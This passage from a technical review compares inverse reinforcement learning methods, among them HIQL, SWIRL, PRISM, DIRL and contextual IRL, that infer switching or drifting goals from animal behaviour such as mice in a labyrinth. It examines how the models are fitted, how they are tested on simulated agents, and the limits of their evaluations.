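On the commuter's trip, the expected number of changes from late to ordinary is 0.90 and the expected number of late steps before the last junction is 2.61, so the estimated chance of such a change would rise from 0.10 to 0.35 based on this trip alone. Similarly, the new starting share $\rho_i$ is the average of $w_0(i)$ across trajectories.

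The third part is an ordinary IRL problem for each intention, in which step $t$ has weight $w_t(i)$. Zhu and colleagues approximate this weighting by randomly including each step in intention $i$'s sample with probability $w_t(i)$. A step can therefore appear in several samples or in none, which adds randomness that exact EM doesn't have. To reduce EM's dependence on its starting guess, they ran the algorithm from ten random starting points. Each starting point set the chance of keeping the same intention from one step to the next at about 95%.

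### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Instead of guessing a reward and adjusting it until the behaviour fits, HIQL uses a solver from *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) that works in the other direction, from the frequencies of the actions to the reward. It starts from the log-odds formula for a Boltzmann policy, in which (with $\beta=1$) the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their $Q$ values. The solver subtracts the discounted value of what follows from the log-probability of each action,

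$$\mu(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and the log-odds formula becomes $r(s,a)-\mu(s,a)=r(s,b)-\mu(s,b)$. Since this holds for every pair of actions, the rewards in a state must be

$$r(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the same for all actions in that state.

The solver counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, computes $\mu$ from its current estimate of $Q$, solves a small set of linear equations for the rewards, updates $Q$, and repeats until the values converge. A second version needs no transition probabilities because it updates running averages from the recorded steps. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* reports that this family of algorithms ran up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods on a simulated benchmark.

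The choices don't determine $c(s)$. The usual least-squares routine returns the smallest solution, in which the rewards in each state average to zero. If the two roads lead to equally good places, the late commuter's choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become rewards of +1.10 and −1.10.

This convention affects how the reward can be interpreted. Suppose the commuter takes the toll road only because it passes a good café. The commuter enjoys the café whatever they do next, so every action there has the same reward, which the convention sets to zero. The solver then assigns the café's whole value to the decision to take the toll road. The fitted policy is correct, but if the café moved to the free road, the reward would still favour the toll road.

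HIQL's table has a separate reward for every action in every state, so some choice of rewards can reproduce any set of action frequencies in which no action has probability zero. HIQL's likelihood is therefore the same as that of a hidden Markov model with $K$ freely chosen policies and no rewards. A high likelihood can be evidence that the agent alternates between two ways of behaving, but not that the inferred rewards are right. Rewards that depend only on the state can't match every policy, so a good fit with them gives some evidence about the form of the reward.

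### Switches with a cause

In HIQL, a change of goal is equally likely in every state, which is often implausible. An animal that has just drunk has a reason to go somewhere else, so its location helps predict when its goal will change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed SWIRL, a model in which the switching probabilities depend on the current state. The forward-backward formulas stay the same except that $\Lambda_{ij}$ becomes $\Lambda_{ij}(s_{t-1})$. On a 25-cell grid with two intentions, a full table of these probabilities has 50 free entries instead of 2.

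SWIRL also lets the reward depend on the last $L$ states. For example, if a water port gives one drink per visit, a sensible animal drinks and leaves. But if the reward depends only on the current location, staying at the port is as attractive as arriving, so the departure can only be modeled as a change of goal or as noise. With $L=2$, the reward can be high for arriving and lower for staying.

To plan with such a reward, SWIRL treats each short history as a state. The ordinary equations then apply, but the number of states grows quickly. A 25-cell grid has 625 pairs of successive locations, and a maze with 127 locations has 16,129. The main version of SWIRL fits its rewards with gradient steps computed through 100 rounds of a planning algorithm, rather than with HIQL's solver.

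Ke and colleagues name the variants by these two choices. "I" means that switching is independent of the state, "S" means that it depends on the state, and the number is $L$. HIQL corresponds to I-1, the locally consistent model to S-1 and the full model to S-2. The full model can describe a departure from the water port either as a change of goal triggered by the port or as part of a single goal that rewards leaving. The animal's next moves can help distinguish the two. If it walks straight home, a change of goal is a better explanation than a reward for stepping away from the port.

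A fixed window still can't represent causes that build up slowly, such as fatigue. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the transition matrix with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the trajectory after each step. Their model, PRISM, turns that summary into a weight $f_t(k)$ for each intention and combines it with the current action:

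$$w_t(k)=\frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The network has about 50,000 parameters in its basic form. In each round of EM, the algorithm trains it to predict the current weights $w_t(k)$ and refits the rewards with the same solver as HIQL, using the weights directly. The algorithm no longer needs a backward pass, so the expectation step's running time grows with $K$ rather than $K^2$. An optional penalty discourages the weights from changing quickly, but Sheng and colleagues set it to zero in their gridworld test.

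PRISM keeps track of what causes a switch better than HIQL does, but without a backward pass, its recurrent network uses only the steps up to the present. Later choices therefore can't change its estimate of the goal at an earlier step. At the commuter's fourth junction, a network that had learnt the true switching rule would give a 45% probability of being in a hurry whether the commuter then took the slow road twice or the fast road twice. HIQL gives 10% in the first case and 82% in the second.

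Scoring PRISM's predictions is also a problem because the network's input at each step includes the action the agent takes at that step. The network could therefore put all its weight on the late intention when the choice is fast and on the ordinary intention when it is slow. The commuter's two possible choices would then get "probabilities" of 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7. If the held-out likelihood uses these weights, it isn't a true forecast and could favour PRISM over methods that predict an action without having it as input.

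### Gradual drift

Hunger and tiredness usually grow bit by bit, and a model that allows only jumps may cut a gradual change into artificial pieces. In 2022 Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, proposed a model of gradual change, known as DIRL. It writes the reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of $K$ goal maps:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad g_{k,t}=g_{k,t-1}+\varepsilon_{k,t},\qquad \varepsilon_{k,t}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

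The map $u_k$ assigns each state a value, such as a high value at the water port and low values elsewhere. The weight $g_{k,t}$ determines how much that map matters at time $t$. It follows a Gaussian random walk, so each weight equals the previous one plus a random change. A small $\sigma$ makes the reward drift slowly, and a larger one allows faster changes. Unlike a switching model, DIRL can represent an agent that wants both water and home at once, in proportions that change over time.

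Without the maps, a model would need $S\times T$ numbers to give each of $S$ states a separate reward at each of $T$ times. With $K$ maps, DIRL needs $(S+T)\times K$. For 25 states, 50 time steps and two maps, that is 150 numbers instead of 1,250. The random walk reduces the effective number further by tying successive weights together.

The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the demonstrations more probable, with a penalty on large values. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on abrupt changes. At each time step, it computes the policy as if the current reward would never change, so DIRL also leaves out any planning for future changes of goal.

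The maps are less certain than the total reward. Doubling a map and halving its weights changes nothing, and neither does adding the same constant to the reward of every state at a given time. The same total can also come from different pairs of maps. If $W$ is a water map with weight $a$ and $H$ is a home map with weight $b$, then

$$aW+bH=\frac{a+b}{2}(W+H)+\frac{a-b}{2}(W-H).$$

An analyst who found the pair on the right might describe one drive as "water or home" and the other as "water rather than home". Both descriptions fit the choices equally well, so the analyst needs evidence other than the fit to justify a name for a map.

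DIRL also assumes that all the demonstrations follow the same schedule, because its weights depend on the time step but not on the trajectory. Suppose a hundred commuters each stop hurrying abruptly, but at different junctions. The proportion still in a hurry falls gradually, and DIRL's shared weight will tend to do the same, even though no commuter's goal changed gradually. Increasing $\sigma$ doesn't solve this, because it only lets the weights change suddenly for everyone at once.

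*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a related method. It fits time-varying weights on recurring patterns of behaviour, then recovers a time-varying reward by subtracting the discounted value of what follows, much as HIQL's solver does. The behavioural model works for continuous movement, but the subtraction is practical only when the states are discrete, so the researchers checked the recovered rewards in discrete experiments.

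### Tests where the truth is known

Researchers first test these methods on simulated agents, whose rewards they set. Ashwood and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid whose interest in water faded over 50 steps as its interest in home grew. They generated 200 trajectories and fitted DIRL to 160 of them. After the researchers adjusted the results for differences that leave behaviour unchanged, DIRL had accurately recovered both maps, their weights and the changing rewards. However, models with two and three maps predicted the remaining trajectories equally well. The researchers chose two so that they could compare the result with the truth, a reason that would not apply to data from real animals.

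This test shows that the fitting procedure works when goals drift on a common schedule, as DIRL assumes. Zhu and colleagues also tested DIRL and HIQL on an agent whose goals change abruptly. The agent started in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and headed for the opposite corner. Each time it hit a barrier, it had a 30% chance of switching between two goals, reaching the destination and returning to the start. If it was still on the way at the eighth step, it had a 50% chance of giving up. They generated 1,024 trajectories and varied DIRL's $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10.

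With two intentions, HIQL's predictions came close to the best possible as the data grew, while DIRL improved little over a single reward. HIQL also matched the average probability that the agent had given up at each step, whereas DIRL's estimate was too high early on and too low after the eighth step. The value of DIRL's $\sigma$ made hardly any difference when there was enough data, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that DIRL struggles to represent sudden changes. DIRL's shared schedule could also explain its poor results. The simulated agents switched at different times, so DIRL would have struggled even if each had changed gradually. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

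HIQL also predicted better than DIRL when both had only one intention, so part of its lead came from something other than switching. Zhu and colleagues credit the closed-form solver, but HIQL's separate reward for every action also gives it more freedom than DIRL's single reward per state. For each fit, they kept whichever of the ten starts scored best on the test data, which makes HIQL's score somewhat optimistic.

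The results were less clear for the recovered rewards than for the predictions. The researchers measured error by squaring the differences between the true value of following the recovered reward and the true value of the demonstrator's own policy. HIQL had an error of 5.58 for reaching the destination and 6.39 for giving up. DIRL made worse predictions, but with its best setting it had an error of only 2.97 for reaching the destination, which was the main goal. It did poorly on giving up.

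Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL in a gridworld of 25 cells, using a simulated agent that alternated between wanting water and wanting to go home. The agent was more likely to switch goals after reaching either place. It received a reward for entering or leaving the water cell, but not for staying there. The researchers simulated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each, fitted each variant to 160 of them (80,000 steps in total), and repeated the fits ten times.

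| Variant | Switching depends on location | Reward depends on previous location | Predicted better than one reward | Found the switches reliably | Recovered the rewards accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 (HIQL) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| I-2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| S-1 (locally consistent) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| S-2 (full SWIRL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four variants beat a single reward on held-out likelihood, so the data contained more than one way of behaving, but only the full model recovered the agent's rewards. S-1 found the switches reliably, but its rewards can't distinguish arriving at the water from staying there. I-2's rewards can, but it didn't find the switches reliably, so steps taken for one goal probably affected the reward it fitted for the other. An analyst who compared only I-1 with a single reward would see better prediction and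 could wrongly conclude that the two fitted rewards were the agent's own.

The full model also had the highest likelihood, so in this simulation the best predictor was the right model. Ke and colleagues suggest comparing the variants to test what kind of history an animal's behaviour depends on. The comparison can identify the right structure when one of the candidates contains it, as S-2 did here, but it can't show that a better model is missing from the list.

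To test how much noise the full model could tolerate, the researchers shuffled some of the states and actions in the training data. Performance stayed high with less than 10% shuffled and reasonable up to about 30%, then fell. A version of SWIRL that doesn't need the transition probabilities recovered rewards that had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ones. It found the important locations, but the rest of its reward map was noisier.

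In PRISM's test, goal changes depended on a longer history. The grid again had one policy for reaching a destination and another for giving up, but the agent now carried a hidden frustration counter that rose by one at each barrier it met. The probability of switching was 0.15 times the count, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter reset to zero after each switch. A transition matrix can't represent this rule, because the current intention doesn't indicate how many barriers the agent has met since the last switch.

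Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, with HIQL close behind. In an example trajectory, PRISM's probability of giving up rose with the hidden counter and changed sharply after repeated barriers. The researchers measured value error as an average absolute difference, so the numbers aren't comparable with the squared errors in HIQL's own test. Lower is better:

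| Method | Reaching the destination | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, same solver as HIQL and PRISM | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| One reward, maximum causal entropy | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| One reward, maximum entropy | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

PRISM had the lowest error for the intention to give up but not for the main goal, although Sheng and colleagues write that it had the lowest for both. On the main goal, the single reward had an error of 2.06 and PRISM had 2.40, even though the single reward gave worse predictions. The difference is about the size of PRISM's variation between fits, so it doesn't establish that either reward is better. Still, PRISM's better predictions brought no visible improvement in the reward for the main goal. One likely reason is that most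 steps were taken toward that goal. A single reward fitted to all the data then resembles the main one, while a switching model assigns some of the relevant steps to the wrong intention.

The switching models did help with the rarer goal, where PRISM reduced the error by 17%, from 6.74 to 5.60. The improvement was larger when measured only from the starting cell, where the shortfall fell from 9.20 to 6.02. For the main goal, the choice of solver mattered much more than the number of intentions. Replacing maximum causal entropy with the closed-form solver cut the error with a single reward from 5.32 to 2.06, whereas adding a second intention made no improvement.

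Better held-out prediction therefore doesn't show that the recovered rewards are right. The likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of actions, so a common goal can dominate it while a rare one remains badly estimated. Any two rewards that produce the same choices also have the same likelihood. Value error is a lenient test too when researchers compute it on the grid that produced the demonstrations, because a reward that wrongly assigns the café's attraction to the toll road would pass. Moving the barriers or the destination after fitting would be a harder test, similar to the new randomised maps in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

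## Do different models find the same goals in the same animals?

Researchers don't know a mouse's true reward, so they can't compare it with the inferred one as they do for simulated agents. One alternative is to fit several models to the same animals and check whether the inferred goals match. A match doesn't prove that the goals are real, because the models share many assumptions. But if the goals differ, at least some of them must come from the model or from the way researchers prepared the data.

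The best dataset for this comparison is Rosenberg and colleagues' 2021 recordings of mice in a labyrinth. Researchers have fitted DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL, PRISM and the 2025 motif model to it. These five analyses come from only three groups, so they are not fully independent. Two researchers worked on both HIQL and PRISM, and three of the motif model's four authors also worked on SWIRL.

### Seven hours in the dark

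The maze is a branching tree with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. The entrance leads to a central junction, whose branches lead to more junctions and eventually to the dead ends. The shortest route from the central junction to any dead end takes six moves.

Two groups of ten mice moved freely through the maze in darkness for seven hours and could return to a home cage at the entrance. One group was short of water, and a port at one of the dead ends gave these mice a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had plenty of water and no access to the port. Within the first hour, the thirsty mice began to take the direct route from the entrance to the port.

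The 90-second limit makes it harder to tell what the mice wanted. A mouse that leaves the port after drinking may have had enough, may be tired, or may still be thirsty but have learnt that the port won't give more water for a while. Its first few steps would be the same in all three cases.

### Two goals or three?

DIRL gives all trajectories the same schedule of changing goals, so Ashwood and colleagues had to find trips that followed a similar course. They clustered trips by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn one sequence of locations into another. This left 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others, each 20 seconds long. Since every mouse made more than a hundred trips, the 200 were less than a fifth of the thirsty mice's trips. The selection also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, made while the mouse was still learning the maze.

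For the thirsty mice, DIRL found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell while the weight on the home map rose, and home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. A third map repeated the water map. For the mice with plenty of water, DIRL again found a home map, along with an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze and made home unattractive.

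Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to the same short trips and used the BIC to choose two intentions for each group. In the thirsty mice, one intention led straight to the port and the other led back to the entrance. They named these "thirsty" and "tired", and named the other group's intentions "exploring" and "tired".

Ke and colleagues studied only the thirsty mice. Instead of selecting similar trips, they cut the raw record of visited locations into 238 runs of 500 steps each, or 119,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 in the short trips. Using SWIRL, they found three reward maps: water, home and explore. Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM to the same 238 runs and also reported three maps, but they chose that number partly to allow comparison with SWIRL.

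| Model | Data | Goals of the thirsty mice | Goals of the other mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Similar 20-second trips | Water, home | Explore, home |
| HIQL | Same trips as DIRL | Water ("thirsty"), home ("tired") | Explore, home ("tired") |
| SWIRL | Uncut runs of 500 steps | Water, home, explore | Not studied |
| PRISM | Same runs as SWIRL | Water, home, explore | Not studied |

All four models found that the thirsty mice sometimes headed for water and sometimes for home. Their results differ on exploration, and much of the difference is probably due to how the data were prepared. A search for similar trips tends to discard wandering routes, because two of them rarely match step by step. Sheng and colleagues write that DIRL identified the same three goals as PRISM, but DIRL found only two in the thirsty mice and all three only across both groups of mice combined.

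The selection also affects the apparent order of the goals. A 20-second trip is long enough for only one drink, so a mouse that has just drunk has no reason to seek water again before the recording ends. HIQL estimated that a switch from "thirsty" to "tired" was more likely than a switch back, but this may be true only of the selected trips and not of the whole night.

However, the analyses that found two goals and those that found three also used different models. Fitting one model to both versions of the data would show how much of the difference comes from the selection.

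### Is exploring a goal?

The water and home maps point to places that researchers can identify without any model, but exploration has no such target. In PRISM's version, the preferred moves spread over the outer parts of the maze, and the model assigns them lower confidence than moves towards water or home. If every place has the same reward, a Boltzmann agent chooses its moves at random. A nearly flat reward map could therefore describe a curious mouse, but it could also fit whatever moves the other two maps fail to explain.

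Adding a fourth mode to SWIRL mostly split exploration into two modes with similar maps. This fits the idea that "explore" is a mixed category, but it could also mean that mice explore in more than one way.

A curious mouse should prefer places it hasn't visited recently. The main version of SWIRL can't represent this preference, because its reward depends only on the current and previous locations. Ke and colleagues found that versions with a memory of three or four locations predicted the mice's movements better, while the division into modes hardly changed. They suggest the mice rely on a longer history because they don't know the whole maze. To test for curiosity more directly, researchers could check whether mice in the explore mode reach new dead ends faster than a simulated mouse with the same turning habits but no memory.

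HIQL's exploring intention seems too brief for a goal that is supposed to organise a mouse's behaviour. An exploring mouse was estimated to be more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to continue exploring, so a spell of exploring lasts less than two steps on average, which is under two seconds in these data.

### Do the goals change abruptly?

HIQL predicted held-out trips better than DIRL in both groups of mice. Adding intentions also improved HIQL much more than adding maps improved DIRL. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a mouse's goals probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

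Part of HIQL's lead is probably unrelated to how goals change, since it also beat DIRL in the simulated grid when each had a single intention. In the maze, HIQL fits a separate reward for every action, which gives it 508 reward values per intention, while DIRL has 127 per map. HIQL still had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters, provided it had more than one intention. But Zhu and colleagues again kept the starting point that did best on the held-out trips, so HIQL's score is somewhat inflated here too.

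DIRL's shared schedule is also a disadvantage, whether goals change abruptly or gradually. Suppose that after six seconds half the mice are heading for the port and half for home. DIRL has to model every mouse as undecided, while HIQL can use each mouse's direction to predict that it will continue that way.

HIQL's estimated probability of the "thirsty" intention falls gradually when averaged over the 200 trips, but, as with the hundred commuters, either abrupt or gradual changes on individual trips could produce that average. A fair test would use the same form of reward and the same fitting method for both models, and let the gradual model follow a separate schedule on each trip.

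Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2022 study, co-authored by two of DIRL's creators, Ashwood and Pillow, in which mice alternated between discrete strategies while making perceptual decisions. The study supports the idea that mice abruptly change how they approach a task, but it doesn't show that their desire for water changes abruptly. Both accounts could be partly right, since thirst might fade slowly while the mouse decides to turn back at a single moment.

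PRISM can represent this combination because its recurrent network can track a slow build-up to a sudden change of goal. On the uncut runs, its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, against −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM typically gave the move a mouse actually made a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. But PRISM's network receives the current action as part of its input, so the comparison may favour it unfairly. None of the teams compared switching with drift on the uncut runs, where DIRL's shared schedule would make little sense.

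### Can goals be blended?

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* proposes that behaviour consists of components, called motifs, that an animal can combine. Each motif assigns a number to every action in every state. The value of an action is a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i u_i\,\phi_i(s,a),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a motif and $u_i$ is its current weight. The method learns the motifs from the way actions lead from one state to another, and then fits the weights to the animal's choices. Two goals can share a motif, and several motifs can be active at once.

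The researchers began with an existing division of the maze runs into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, and fitted a separate set of weights to each. The analysis is therefore not independent evidence that the mice had three goals. The model was designed for blending and allows the three goals to share motifs, but the goals it found were fairly separate, with most motifs mattering mainly for one of them. The researchers interpret this as competition between the underlying motivations.

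Their case for continuous change rests mainly on a different dataset, which tracks eight body parts of freely moving mice 30 times a second. They let the weights drift over time, and the resulting description matched human labels of the behaviour better than three alternatives, including a widely used method that divides movement into discrete units. It could also describe a mouse that sniffs while walking, which a single label can't. But movements that overlap within a fraction of a second are weak evidence about whether a mouse can want water and home at the same time.

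### Checks against outside evidence

For the control mice, which had plenty of water and couldn't drink at the port, DIRL gave the port's location almost the same reward as the average location in the maze. The thirsty mice's water map therefore reflects something about water rather than the shape of the maze.

Ke and colleagues checked where SWIRL's segments ended. In a held-out run they show in detail, visits to the port consistently came at the end of a water segment, and visits to the central junction typically came at the end of a home segment. They hadn't given the model the locations of the port or the home cage. The simpler variants, including the one equivalent to HIQL, produced many rapid switches and some water segments in which the mouse never reached the port.

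PRISM's segments also lined up with visits to the port and home. However, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching in this analysis and in none of their others, which helped produce long, tidy segments.

These matches are encouraging, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because the models divide up data that includes the visits. SWIRL can also learn that arriving at a certain location tends to end a mode. A stronger test would compare visits that produced water with visits during the 90-second wait. If the water mode reflects thirst, it should usually end after a drink and continue after a failed attempt.

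SWIRL's water map is also consistent with the 90-second limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, it assigns a reward of 1.0 to arriving at the port, 0.9 to leaving it and 0.7 to staying. But the high reward for leaving may reflect what the mice had learnt about the port rather than something they enjoyed. If the port gave water continuously, a thirsty mouse would presumably stay, and the fitted reward would predict the wrong behaviour.

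Brain recordings offer evidence that doesn't come from the animal's movements. Ke and colleagues also fitted SWIRL to 159 recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena. During these recordings, an earlier team had measured dopamine in part of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. A state was a type of behaviour, such as grooming or sniffing, and an action was the choice of the next behaviour. The model included the nine most common behaviours and five modes.

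In two of the five modes, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with average dopamine fluctuations, so they account for about 16% and 23% of the variation in dopamine in those modes. This is some evidence that the model captures more than a convenient summary of behaviour, but it is limited because these were the modes with relatively high correlations. We also shouldn't expect a perfect match, since many neuroscientists think dopamine tracks how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, rather than reward itself.

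Two modes that strongly reward pausing became more common later in the recordings, which fits the earlier team's report that the mice slowed down over time. None of this confirms the three goals in the maze, because the arena had no water port and the model's states were behaviours instead of places.

Dopamine also varies from one occasion to the next when an animal does the same thing. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the reward for an action as a random quantity and infer its whole distribution, not just its average. Let $F_E(z)$ be the probability that the demonstrator's total reward is at most $z$, and $F_\pi(z)$ the same probability for the policy that the model is learning. They look for rewards that make

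$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\max\{0,\;F_E(z)-F_\pi(z)\}\,dz$$

small. The integral is zero when the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learned policy to exceed every possible total. This offers another explanation for variable behaviour, in which a mouse has one goal whose payoff varies by chance. Unlike a hidden goal, such chance variation need not persist from one step to the next.

### When the situation changes on cue

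In the maze, researchers have to guess when a mouse's situation changed. Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to a task in which the experimenters controlled the change. Nine thirsty mice chose repeatedly between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had made at least 20 choices and gotten 75% of the last 15 right, the water moved to the other spout. The data cover 64 sessions averaging about 87 choices each.

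The model's state consisted of the last three choices and whether each had been correct. Models with several intentions predicted the mice substantially better than models with one. The BIC supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they found them easier to interpret biologically:

| Intention | What the mouse does | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a success, switches after an error | 86% |
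| Disengaged | Usually stays after a success, chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches sides whatever happened last time | 56% |

The differences in accuracy largely follow from the rules. For example, a mouse that always switches sides will be right exactly half the time within a block. The similarity between mice also arises partly because the researchers started each animal's fit from the solution for the whole group.

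The timing of the modes is more informative. Exploration occurred mainly just after the water had moved and lasted only a few choices before exploitation gradually took over again. Exploration was also more likely when the mouse had been exploiting just before the move. Zhu and colleagues interpret this exploration as a deliberate search by an animal that understands the task, unlike the more passive behaviour of a disengaged one.

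The same mode therefore tends to return when the same kind of situation returns, as we would expect if the mouse's values depended on the situation. But a mouse that only ever wanted water would also change its behaviour when the usual spout stopped working. The three intentions may be three ways of pursuing one goal, with changes in the mouse's beliefs about where to find water, rather than in its values, explaining the switches between them.

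## What can be learned when the situation is observed?

In the spout task, the experimenters knew when the water had moved, but HIQL had to infer the mouse's mode from its choices and their results. If the analyst has a record of the situation, the model can take it as an input and learn a rule that turns a description of the situation into a reward. The rule also gives a reward for situations that never came up in the data, but the accuracy of that reward depends on the form of the rule and on what the record leaves out.

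### From a context to a reward

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of ordinary ones with the same states and actions. A context $c$ is a list of $d$ recorded facts that stay the same throughout an episode. It determines the reward function and may also affect the transition probabilities. Belogolovsky and colleagues describe each state by $k$ features and assume that the reward is linear in both lists:

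$$r_c(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_i\,W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s).$$

The entry $W_{ij}$ is the amount that context feature $i$ adds to the weight on state feature $j$. All contexts share the matrix $W$, so the analyst has $dk$ numbers to estimate, no matter how many contexts there are.

One of their tests is a driving simulator in which an ambulance may leave the road as long as it drives fast and hits nothing, while a bus should avoid collisions and the roadside. Suppose the ambulance's weights on speed, leaving the road and collisions are 1, 0 and −1, and the bus's are 0.2, −1 and −1. In their linear model, the entries of $c$ are non-negative and sum to one, so each context is a blend of basic situations. A vehicle halfway between the ambulance and the bus would have weights of 0.6, −0.5 and −1.

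An analyst could instead include the context in the state and run ordinary IRL with one reward. As with the commuter's lateness feature, this describes the same choices but takes longer to compute. In a small grid world, ordinary IRL took longer as the number of contexts grew, while the contextual method's running time stayed flat.

### Fitting the map

Let $\mu_c^\pi$ be the list of discounted feature totals that policy $\pi$ collects on average in context $c$, and let $\mu_c^E$ be the demonstrator's totals. The method minimises

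$$L(W)=\mathbb E_c\Big[\max_\pi\; c^\top W\,(\mu_c^\pi-\mu_c^E)\Big],$$

which is how much better than the demonstrator an agent could do if $W$ were right. The loss is never negative, because the agent could always copy the demonstrator. It is zero when the demonstrator's policy is optimal in every context.

For any fixed policy, the expression inside the maximum is a straight-line function of $W$. The maximum of such functions is convex, and so is the average over contexts. Unlike EM, the procedure therefore can't get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. But the loss has kinks wherever the best policy changes, so it doesn't have a gradient everywhere. Belogolovsky and colleagues use a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the function at one point and never rises above it. They solve for the best policy $\hat\pi$ under the current $W$ and compute

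$$g_{ij}=c_i\,\big(\mu_{c,j}^{\hat\pi}-\mu_{c,j}^{E}\big).$$

The plane never rises above the function because keeping $\hat\pi$ when $W$ changes can't achieve more than the new maximum. The algorithm subtracts a small multiple of $g$ from $W$ and rescales the result. If the current policy spends three discounted steps off the road in the bus context and the real bus spends none, the update lowers the bus's weight on leaving the road. For a vehicle halfway between bus and ambulance, it lowers the bus's and the ambulance's weights by half as much each.

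After $T$ demonstrations, each in a freshly sampled context, the average of the estimates has a loss within

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{dk}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}\right)$$

of the minimum. Four times as many demonstrations halve this bound, and one trajectory per context is enough, apart from a small error for cutting trajectories short. A variant replaces $\sqrt{dk}$ with $\sqrt{\log(dk)}$ but requires the entries of $W$ to be non-negative and sum to one.

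These guarantees assume that the demonstrators act optimally, that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and that the linear form is correct. They also apply to the loss, not to $W$ itself. A reward that is the same in every state has zero loss because it makes every policy optimal, so a small loss doesn't prove that the map is right.

### Situations missing from the data

Suppose the commuter is exactly 20 minutes behind schedule on every late morning, and that the log-odds of taking the fast road are −1.39 at zero minutes and 2.20 at 20. A map that is linear in minutes gives log-odds of 0.41 at 10 minutes, which predicts the fast road on 60% of such mornings. This prediction is correct if the value of the fast road does rise steadily with each minute. An analyst who fitted a separate reward to each context could not predict the choice at 10 minutes, because nothing would connect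 the two rewards.

This conclusion depends entirely on the linear form, which may be wrong. With a fixed penalty for being late at all, like the one Bento and colleagues inferred for Los Angeles drivers, the commuter's preference would jump at the point where only the fast road would get them there on time.

Interactions between context features cause a different kind of failure. Suppose that on some mornings the commuter can join the first meeting by phone, which removes the reason to hurry:

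| Running late | Can join by phone | In the data | Actual use of the fast road | Linear map's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20% | 90% |

The linear map fits all three recorded situations perfectly but is badly wrong about the fourth, a late morning with the phone option. If $\ell$ marks a late morning and $p$ a morning with the phone option, the true log-odds are $-1.39+3.58\,\ell(1-p)$. The product $\ell p$ is zero in every recorded situation, so the data cannot determine its coefficient. A neural network could represent the product, but it would have no data from which to learn its effect. Ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and few datasets will cover them all.

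In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested contexts that combine a goal, such as a target speed, with a physics setting, such as the amount of friction, in new ways. Training included each goal and each setting, but not the combinations used in the test. The reward is the sum of a goal term and a physics term, each computed by a separate network. On four simulated walking and swimming robots, the method reached 93 to 97% of the expert's return in new combinations. With a single network for both factors, tested on three of the robots, it reached only 27 to 59%.

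However, the learner also received 20% of the states from one expert run in the new pairing. Splitting the reward into two terms helped it learn from so few states, but it still needed some. On one robot, the return fell from 95% of the expert's to 53% when the learner received 10% of the states, to 27% with 5%, and to 4% with none. The competing methods also failed without any states from the new pairing.

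Another option is to build a plausible interaction into the model. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, consider a robot that should keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot. They assume that the person's trade-offs between safety and efficiency stay fixed while the context changes how much each feature matters. The reward is

$$R(s)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),\,s\big),$$

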